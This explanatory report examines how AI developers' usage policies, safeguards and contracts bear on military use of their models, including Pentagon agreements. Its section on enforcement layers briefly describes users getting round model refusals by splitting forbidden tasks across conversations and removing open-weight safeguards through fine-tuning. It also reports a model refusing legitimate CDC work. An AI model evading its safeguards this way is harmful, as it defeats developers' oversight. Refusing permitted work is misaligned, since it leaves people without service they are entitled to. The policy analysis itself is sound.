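# AI developers' usage policies and the military use of commercial models

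## Kill chains, usage policies and the routes from a commercial model to a weapon

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers of large AI models publish rules on how people may use their models, and some of these rules forbid weapons work. Armed forces meanwhile buy, download or adapt the same technology. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Since January 2026 the Pentagon has also pressed its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", a contract term under which only the law, not company policy, limits how it uses a model. How far a developer's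 rules can limit military use depends largely on what the software does in an attack and who controls the computer it runs on.

### The kill chain

Military planners divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain. US forces usually count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Finding means detecting something that may be worth attacking and working out what it is. Analysts have long done this with aircraft sensors, satellite pictures and intercepted signals, and they now also search what people post online. A language model can read posts from several social networks and judge which accounts belong to the same person, one of the tasks in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Fixing means confirming the target's identity and locating it precisely enough to act. A model might estimate where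 someone took a photograph from details such as the name of a pub. Tracking means continuing to watch the target as it moves. Software follows a vehicle from frame to frame of drone video, and if it loses the vehicle, the crew has to fix the target again.

Most of the judgement happens in the step called "target". Staff check that the attack would be lawful, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. Software can help match targets to weapons faster. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Kropyva, an app into which Ukrainian gunners enter enemy coordinates. The app works out the aiming data and sends it with the coordinates to the nearest available artillery battery. This routinely cuts the time from order to strike to as little as a tenth. Volunteers built Kropyva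 in 2014 with ordinary software methods and no machine learning, so a fast kill chain does not necessarily involve AI.

Engaging means sending the order and striking. Software may steer a drone over the last stretch of its flight during this step. Assessing means checking the result and deciding whether to strike again. Image-analysis programs can help find damage in satellite and drone pictures.

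In practice the steps overlap. A single armed drone with a good camera can carry out all six, and staff often work on several at once. A commercial model can enter the chain during an operation, when an officer asks it questions, or months earlier, when an engineer uses it to write tracking or steering code. In the engineer's case, the weapon runs code written with the model's help, although the model itself has no connection to the weapon and handles no information about any real target.

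### Decision support, terminal guidance and full autonomy

Public argument about "AI weapons" tends to run together three roles that differ in what the person does.

A decision-support system sorts intelligence, suggests targets or drafts plans, and people then decide. One example is the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform that the software company Palantir supplies to US forces. How much the people deciding add depends on whether they have enough time and information to disagree with the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system more than its record warrants, and notes that some decisions come too quickly for human review. Neither point is specific to war, but both seem likely to apply to a targeting cell working through a long list of suggestions.

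Terminal guidance starts after a person has chosen the target. On current Ukrainian first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video link, the operator locks onto a target and onboard machine vision flies the last few hundred metres. Anthropic says this stretch is automated because jamming can break the link and because the drone and target move too fast relative to each other for a human pilot to cope. If the tracker slipped from the chosen truck to a similar one beside it, the drone would hit something nobody chose.

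A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the choice. CSIS found that AI in Ukraine played a mostly supportive role and was not yet operating in fully autonomous modes on the battlefield. Its evidence runs to about 2024, which is old for a war in which, according to CSIS, Russian forces sometimes adapted to a new Ukrainian technique within two or three days.

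These distinctions determine what a developer's promise covers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons among its "red lines". Using a model to rank targets for an officer to approve does not cross that line. On a natural reading, using one to help an engineer improve terminal guidance for a drone whose operator picks the target does not cross it either.

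### Usage policies and the layers that enforce them

A usage policy is a developer's published list of what its models may and may not be used for. It binds customers because they accept it along with the terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, state that they form a contract and incorporate the policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's software. In October 2026 ConductAtlas, a service that archives such documents, captured a revised version with a stated effective date of 12 November 2026. The policy forbids, among other things, developing software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and mounting weapons on drones. It also allows Anthropic to agree different restrictions with government customers. *Regulatory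 gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of five developers and found weapons clauses only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Behind the text stand several layers of enforcement, and each needs something in order to work.

A developer can enforce the contract itself only if it knows who the counterparty is and has some way to learn about a breach. It may then end the agreement or sue, but the use will already have happened.

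Trained refusal is different in kind because the developer builds it into the model during training, so it goes wherever the model goes and needs no network link or staff. It depends on the model being unmodified and on the request's text revealing its purpose, since the model has little else to judge by. The model can therefore refuse legitimate requests and comply with disguised harmful ones. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals because it was using the general commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users who get round refusals by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and asking about each in a separate conversation. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

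A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the forbidden kinds. It has to run on the server, between the user and the model. Anthropic added classifiers for weapons development after it found people misusing Claude for that purpose. It expects the classifiers to make mistakes because the underlying engineering is dual-use. For example, code that keeps a camera drone on course in wind will also keep an armed drone on course.

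Monitoring covers many requests over days or weeks, so it has a better chance of spotting a project that a user has split across them. It requires logs that the developer can read. On Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security users, a safeguard gives prompts a risk score, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the safeguard cannot intervene.

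A developer can ban only accounts it controls, and a ban won't keep a person out unless the developer can recognise them under a new name. Developers ban users on a large scale. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans. Those totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many cases involved weapons.

Withdrawal of service cuts off a whole customer. A developer can end the contract or switch off the model, but it may be unable to switch off a model that runs on somebody else's servers. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). A customer in that position would have to switch the model off itself. Neither a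 ban nor a withdrawal affects what the model has already produced, so steering code that a user has copied will still work.

### Four routes into military use

**A contractor's platform.** The developer sells the model to a government, or to a defence company that builds it into its own product, and the model runs inside a restricted network. US forces accessed Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The court called the usage policy there "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means, and found that the company cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with the model.

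OpenAI describes a stronger position under its own agreement. It says that its models run only in the cloud, with classifiers that it operates and updates, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved, so it can check independently whether anyone crosses its red lines. The contract language it has published covers permitted uses but not its access to traffic, so that claim rests on OpenAI's word. The company also argues that cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, since those would need a model on the device. This is a fair point about running the model on a drone, but an engineer could still ask a cloud model to write the drone's software, and OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers to catch that.

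One route is an ordinary account on a hosted model, which a soldier, a drone start-up or a volunteer can open like anyone else. The developer or its cloud partner runs the server, so every layer of safeguards can operate. Their weakness is that the user can lie about who they are and what the code is for.

**Downloaded open weights.** Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards by further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, adds that people can use and modify such models without the original developer's oversight.

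One approach researchers are trying is to filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, so that later users have less to unlock. This may suit narrow fields such as pathogen design, but it looks less promising for drones, where the useful knowledge is ordinary programming, control theory and image processing that no developer would want to leave out.

What remains is the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares several, and finds a military restriction in the licence of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A violation leads to termination under Meta's Llama 4 licence, and to restriction of use under Google's Gemma terms and DeepSeek's licence. Termination ends the legal right to use the model, while the downloaded file runs as before. (If a cloud company hosts the open model for paying customers, that company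 can watch and block. The developer still cannot.)

A drone builder can load a small vision model that recognises vehicles or people in camera images onto a consumer computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson, that flies with the drone. The model takes in images and outputs positions. It receives no requests in words that it could refuse, and without a network link nobody outside can observe it. The makers of the chip and the software may attach conditions of sale or licence terms. They can also stop supplying a buyer, but that only affects drones not yet built.

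The table sets these routes against the layers, from the point of view of the developer (for hardware, the maker or software author).

| Route | Contract | Trained refusal | Classifier | Monitoring | Account ban | Withdrawal of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's platform | Yes | Yes, often loosened for the customer | Only if the developer runs it | Only if the developer can read the logs | Usually in the customer's hands | By ending the contract; by switch only if the developer controls the server |
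| Ordinary account on a hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though users can return under new names | Yes |
| Downloaded open weights | Licence only, with unknown users | Until someone removes it | No | No | No | No |
| Consumer hardware with a vision model | Sale or licence terms only | No | No | No | No | No, only future supply |

This prediction is based on how the technology works, and actual cases could contradict it. If it is right, disputes over contractor platforms will be about the wording of contracts, and developers will learn of particular operations from customers or the press. Almost all detailed reports of a developer catching and banning weapons builders will involve accounts on hosted services. Outsiders will discover the use of open weights and consumer hardware, and no developer will have stopped it. The prediction would be weakened if a company remotely blocked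 a strike that used its model on a classified network, or forced an army to stop running a downloaded model.

Testing it is hard because secrecy leaves every kind of evidence partial. Policies and licences are public, but they show only what a developer forbids. Governments and companies keep most military contracts secret and release selected extracts. Court records contain sworn statements, but only on the matters in dispute. Reports from military operations often rely on anonymous officials and seldom establish which model did what. Drone wreckage can prove that a certain chip was on board, but not who sold it to the builder. A developer's misuse investigations cover only its own platform, and the company chooses which cases to publish. Simulation tests measure what a model could do for a weapons engineer, but Anthropic says of its own drone tests that nothing substitutes for testing in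 hardware. Companies' voluntary disclosures do not fill these gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, with questions that include their five largest government contracts and how often they enforce their usage policies. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though both the questions and the list of companies had changed. What happens to models after release was among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

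## What the companies' published policies say about military use

Published policies are the easiest of this evidence to check, since anyone can compare an old version with a new one and see which words were removed. Companies make promises about their own conduct, such as what they will build, in statements of principles, and set rules for customers in usage policies. Google made its pledge against weapons in a statement of principles, so it applied to Google itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic put their weapons bans in usage policies, which apply to their customers.

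### Google's pledge and its removal

Google was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 calling on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month. In response, Google said it would not renew the contract. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that Google published its AI principles on 7 June, only days after confirming that decision. Staff pressure, rather than the principles, therefore ended Google's part in Maven.

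Google listed four kinds of AI application that it would not "design or deploy": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The weapons item also covered other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Software that labels vehicles in drone video has many uses, and Google could have said its principal purpose was analysis, so it is unclear whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

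On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list. *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post by Demis Hassabis, head of its DeepMind laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, replaced it with three broad tenets about innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The post did not mention the promises on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to a blog post that did not mention the promises.

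Google kept the other two items but weakened them. It now says it will "stay consistent with" principles of international law and human rights, and that it will assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. As in 2018, it will also consider whether the work needs custom research or relies on general-purpose technology. Selling a standard Gemini model to an army would presumably be easier to approve than building that army a targeting system. In February 2026, Google still described the 2025 principles as its guide (Google, 2026).

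The February change freed Google to take on work that it had ruled out for itself, but it did not change the rules for customers. Those rules are in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which dates from seven weeks earlier and has no clause on weapons or armed forces. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the December rewrite introduced no new policies.

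### OpenAI: from a general ban to approval case by case

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI removed that ban in a rewrite that day and has not restored it. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) says the rewrite was meant "to be clearer" and does not mention the military. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, a brief news summary, the company wanted to allow discussion of cybersecurity tools that protect critical infrastructure, and other national-security work that would "align with our mission". Sumability also reports that OpenAI dropped its ban on weapons development. If so, OpenAI later restored that ban, because its *Usage policies* (2025) forbade "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons.

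A ban on military use would arguably cover an army's payroll, because it depends on the customer's field rather than the task. Under a weapons ban, an army can become a customer if it doesn't use the model for weapons.

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026 and keeps the 2025 wording on weapons. It also forbids national-security, intelligence and law-enforcement uses "without our review and approval", and requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in those areas. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

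In July 2026, OpenAI explained what it would approve in national-security principles that are now part of the policy. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". It declines to distinguish between offensive and defensive operations. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though a system that automates substantial parts of it needs "heightened scrutiny".

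The passage on autonomy does not require people to approve "every discrete system action", as long as they have made informed choices beforehand about what type of target the system may attack, where, for how long and under what constraints. For example, the principles could permit an officer to send a drone to a ten-kilometre square for two hours with orders to attack any tank it finds. The drone would be a fully autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, because nobody approves the particular tank.

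OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has a more absolute rule, which bars any use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the contract's restrictions "consistent with" OpenAI's published principles. That can be true if the contract is stricter than the principles. In that case, a later contract could be as loose as the principles without violating them.

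### Anthropic: a longer ban, with exceptions for governments

Anthropic's public rules on weapons have become more detailed. In the version of 6 June 2024, one line forbade users to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons and other systems designed to harm or kill people. Today Anthropic has a separate section on weapons, which also covers testing, retrofitted hardware and software components that a weapon needs to operate. ConductAtlas lists new weapons provisions among the changes of November 2026.

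The ban has narrowed in one respect. The 2024 text covered marketing and distributing weapons, but the current text covers buying, selling and transferring them only where that is illegal or gets around regulatory controls. An arms manufacturer now seems to be allowed to use Claude to write a sales brochure. This is consistent with a sentence that ConductAtlas also dates to the latest revision, under which the prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such.

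Both versions forbid tracking people without their consent and name "battlefield management" as an example. The current text extends this ban to analyzing data that has already been collected. The 2024 text covered autonomous weapons only through its general ban, while the current one also lists unmanned and autonomous platforms among the things users may not arm.

The clause on governments is identical in both. Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. In June 2024 Anthropic described a first set of exceptions, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence and sabotage, and providing early warning of military activity. The restrictions on disinformation, censorship,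 malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons remained. The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's safety scale.

Anthropic's public policy forbids all weapons work, and the 2024 exceptions did not change that. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that by early 2026 the company was insisting on only two limits in talks with the Pentagon: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted no company limits at all. It seems that at some point in between, Anthropic became willing to allow military uses that its public policy forbids, though neither version of the policy records that change.

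### xAI and Microsoft

The developer of Grok, xAI, now operates as SpaceXSI. xAI (2025) banned the development of "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction", and SpaceXSI (2026) keeps the phrase unchanged. Neither version of the policy mentions conventional weapons. Both forbid users to "critically harm" human life, destroy property or engage in espionage. Read literally, those clauses would stop a soldier from planning a strike with Grok and a spy agency from using it for espionage. The company is unlikely to intend this, since it offers to design custom models for national-security customers, as Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* reported. However, its policy makes no exception for governments.

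Microsoft's code of conduct for customers of its enterprise AI services has no clause on weapons or armed forces in version 2.0, which dates from April 2025 and was still current that July. Its ban on use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society" is too broad to give much guidance on military work. More specific clauses require customers to keep "appropriate human oversight" over actions that may cause physical harm, and forbid them to persistently track individuals without valid consent. Microsoft also bars US state and local police from using the services for facial recognition, but that clause does not name federal agencies or the military.

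The table covers the rules that each company sets for customers of its hosted models. (Meta and DeepSeek attach their restrictions to the licences of models that anyone can download.)

| Company | Weapons development | Autonomous attack | Surveillance | Government exceptions | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No clause; general ban on facilitating violence | No clause; human supervision for some high-risk decisions, with only civilian examples | No tracking or monitoring without consent | None specific to governments; exceptions possible where public benefit outweighs harm | 17 December 2024 (principles: 4 February 2025) |
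| OpenAI | Banned, conventional weapons included | Human review required; principles accept limits that people set in advance | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling; principles rule out mass domestic surveillance | Yes, case by case | 20 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Banned in detail | Falls under the weapons ban, which names autonomous platforms | Banned, including "battlefield management" | Yes, by contract, in Anthropic's judgment | 12 November 2026 |
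| SpaceXSI | Only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons named | No clause; ban on high-stakes automated decisions that affect safety | No general clause; bans on espionage and stalking | None published | 14 August 2026 |
| Microsoft | No clause; general ban on inflicting harm | Human oversight required where physical harm may result | No persistent tracking without consent | No general one; a few clauses exempt lawful government use | 1 April 2025 (as of July 2025) |

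The differences between the policies affect ordinary military tasks. If an engineer asks for code that steers an armed drone into a truck, OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly forbid it. The other three companies' policies would cover it only under a broad reading of a general clause on violence or harm. If an intelligence analyst asks a model to search intercepted messages and list the places an enemy commander has visited, Anthropic's and Google's tracking clauses apply, as does Microsoft's if the tracking is persistent. OpenAI requires prior approval, and SpaceXSI's position depends on whether the work counts as espionage. Any of these rules could differ for a government customer that has negotiated an exception.

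### Public rules and negotiated exceptions

A public usage policy applies to governments, as to any other customer, unless they negotiate different terms. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, has posted the terms Anthropic wrote for US federal buyers of Claude, which require those buyers to comply with Anthropic's Usage Policy. A negotiated exception is a clause in one customer's contract that replaces part of the public policy. It is just as binding on the parties, but it can remain private. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, for example, classifies the agreement's terms and conditions as the company's confidential information.

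Outsiders learn of an exception if the company describes it, a journalist obtains it or a lawsuit reveals it. Anthropic announced its 2024 exceptions itself, whereas Axios reported in early 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift for the Pentagon the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Google's usage policy has not changed since 2024 and does not disclose this agreement.

Google's later agreement on classified work shows how far the two kinds of text can diverge. It allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web, but provides that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "must not", and the limit no longer applies once somebody judges the oversight appropriate. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational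 decisions, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site. According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The contract mentions autonomous weapons, which the public usage policy does not. A negotiated contract can therefore add limits, even weak ones, as well as remove them, so the rules for a government customer may not be just the public rules with some taken out.

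### The companies' reasons and the objections

Google and OpenAI both cite the defence of democracies. Google's Hassabis and Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" amid global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that, since Google wrote its own list, the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks for using AI safely.

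In a letter, Senator Markey's office correctly called Google's new language vague. Outsiders could hold Google to a promise not to build weapons, whereas almost any contract is compatible with "responsible development." Google does still promise to respect international law, but international law permits many weapons, and the 2018 pledge was meant to be stricter than the law.

OpenAI argues that democratic governments need powerful AI to regulate the technology and to defend themselves, and that adversaries will use it without similar commitments. It wants accountable institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", to decide how governments use AI, and says it supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In a written reply to Amnesty International in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that it prohibits use of its services for war crimes, genocide and other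 illegal acts.

The Intercept (2026) objected that the public would get no proof that OpenAI's Pentagon contract respects the red lines the company says it has. Other critics objected to chief executive Sam Altman's phrase "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, they suspected that OpenAI's technology could be used in autonomous weapons as long as a person answered for the decision. OpenAI defended the agreement by saying that it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, and that other laboratories had "relied primarily on usage policies".

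The July principles are far more explicit than Altman's phrase, but they partly confirm the suspicion because they allow limits set in advance to replace approval for each target. They also largely fail to address The Intercept's complaint. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual partnerships to build up a kind of "case law", but it promises to share those precedents only "with the company".

Anthropic said in 2024 that it had designed its exceptions to allow beneficial uses by carefully selected agencies, and that early warning of military activity could open "a window for diplomacy". It calls the Usage Policy a "living document" that changes as the risks of AI change. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* criticises the government clause for making Anthropic the sole judge of what is adequate and providing no mechanism for telling the public what it has granted. The 2024 announcement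 partly answers this criticism, though it summarises only one set of exceptions. A senior US official made nearly the opposite complaint to Axios, saying that the limits Anthropic kept had too much grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate uses one at a time. More exact exceptions, published where secrecy allows, would partly address both objections.

None of the five companies cites revenue as a reason in these texts. eWeek describes the Google agreement as another step into a lucrative defence market. A commercial motive is plausible, but the policies don't show how much it mattered.

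### The texts as evidence

Three companies loosened their policies before reaching military agreements. Google dropped its pledge about fourteen months before its classified agreement with the Pentagon, and OpenAI deleted its military ban about two years before its own. Anthropic announced exceptions a year before it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A deleted ban or a new exception may be an early sign that a company wants military customers, but three cases are few, and xAI reached a classified agreement without changing its weapons clause. OpenAI's changelog and Google's blog post show that companies' own notices are a poor guide to these changes, so finding them requires comparing policy versions line by line.

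Evidence of whether a clause ever stopped anyone has to come from outside the policies. Gizmodo, relaying a report by the news site Semafor, wrote that US law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance, and named the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This suggests the restrictions had some effect in practice, but the agencies' reported complaints do not establish which tasks they gave up or whether they used another company's model instead.

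Google's history is a reason not to overstate the effect of a policy's wording, whether it prohibits military work or allows it. In 2018 the company left Maven before it had published any rule against such work. In 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified agreement, but management held firm (Fortune, 2026). Google had by then removed the pledge they might have cited, but staff also had less influence than in 2018, and the policy texts don't show which change explains the outcome.

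Sometimes even the company could not check afterwards whether a customer had followed its rules. SpaceXSI, for example, offers businesses a service in which it deletes requests and answers within an hour and keeps no logs of them, even for safety purposes.

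## Partnerships and contracts that bring models to armed forces

A developer's public usage rules bind a military customer only to the extent that the contract retains them. Fortune (2024) reported that by November 2024 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said that military work with their models was acceptable and were pursuing it. Few of the resulting contracts are public, so the evidence consists mostly of announcements, extracts that companies chose to publish, leaks to journalists, and contract papers that a news site obtained by suing the Pentagon.

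### Partnerships with defence companies

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud. Meta opened its Llama models to US national-security agencies the same month. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, both developers relied on contractors to meet the government's security and procurement requirements. Using a contractor means a developer doesn't have to build its own accredited servers, but it puts another company between the developer and the model's users.

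A month later OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a US maker of drones and other weapons, to improve systems that defend against hostile drones. The companies said the work would help make sense of data quickly and reduce the load on operators. They published no contract terms, and the announcement did not make clear how directly OpenAI's models would be involved in a decision to fire. Counter-drone systems are defensive, but they still have to find, track and engage a target, usually within seconds.

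The French developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing announced in February 2025 that they would jointly develop vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce actions for a machine. As a co-developer, Mistral has more say over the product than a company that sells access to a general model. Early in 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. If that means the ministry's own servers, Mistral will not be able to see how soldiers use its models any better than Anthropic can in the United States.

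### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts made directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling", to develop AI agents for a range of missions (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend on each contract, so it does not show what any company earned. The announcement mentions no limits on use.

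The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) adds detail from more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join its tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on military missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

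The contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher on military AI, thinks this casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI have since drawn. The phrase alone is weak evidence, because it covers supply trucks and reconnaissance drones as well as weapons. Later versions of the contracts added work that might settle the matter, but the government redacted the descriptions.

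It took a lawsuit to obtain even these details, partly because the Pentagon made the awards as Other Transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules and let it buy prototypes quickly. The journalist Jack Poulson points out that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they were a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The Bulletin found more than $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for the defence work of nine AI firms, each of which had recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had.

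Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, examined why commercial AI firms choose to work with the Pentagon or stay away. Bowne, a lawyer serving in the US armed forces, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of all sizes, with varying experience of defence work, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. The survey included questions on whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their own technology.

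Bowne's thesis found that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. It concluded that contract law and procurement practice were among the most significant obstacles to working with the Pentagon, and that firms preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign promptly and adjust during the work. It recommends that Congress widen the Pentagon's authority to use Other Transactions. That would suit the firms, but it would also put more military AI work under the kind of agreement that outsiders find hardest to trace. Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, well before the Pentagon asked suppliers to give up their own limits on use, so it offers little evidence of how firms respond to that demand.

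### The "any lawful use" directive

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand official on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The Pentagon must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The order seems broad enough to cover a platform such as Maven, whose language model is a component from another supplier.

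The directive does not mention refusals or classifiers, but it may affect them too. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, published in the newsletter thezvi, describes a belief that made both sides care about the wording in the Pentagon's later talks with Anthropic. The belief was that a developer might breach a contract permitting every lawful use if it deliberately built its safeguards to block a lawful request. On this view, a developer needs a limit in the contract before it can safely build the same limit into its software. The newsletter relies partly on private sources and does not claim that this reading is legally correct.

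Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A developer on that schedule has about a month to adapt a model's safeguards for military users and test them. The memorandum ranks the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment".

### The companies that signed

By late February 2026 xAI had a deal to put its model Grok on classified systems. OpenAI followed on 27 February and Google in late April. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

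On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*): SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for cloud systems that hold classified information. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as suppliers of models, and Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers of infrastructure. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

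### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has published more of its wording than the others. Its contract allows "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits.

The company states its red line on autonomous weapons without exceptions, but the contract clause is conditional. It bars the Pentagon from using the model to independently direct such weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of those requires human control in a given case, the clause does not apply. The Pentagon writes its own policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

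OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published text lends this some support for the weapons directive, which it cites by date, but the citation appears in a sentence about testing systems before deployment. thezvi reports that almost all legal opinions on the question reject OpenAI's reading, and adds that the directive would restrict little in practice even if its wording could not change.

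OpenAI amended the surveillance terms within days. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. The amendment of 2 March forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

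Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought the new language was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. But in a post that thezvi quotes, he also described how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, where "surveillance" has a technical meaning that centres on intercepting communications, so searching purchased location records might not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuing activity, so a single search for people who visited a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York might not count as either.

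The amendment protects only Americans, so it places no limit on using the model to find targets abroad. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

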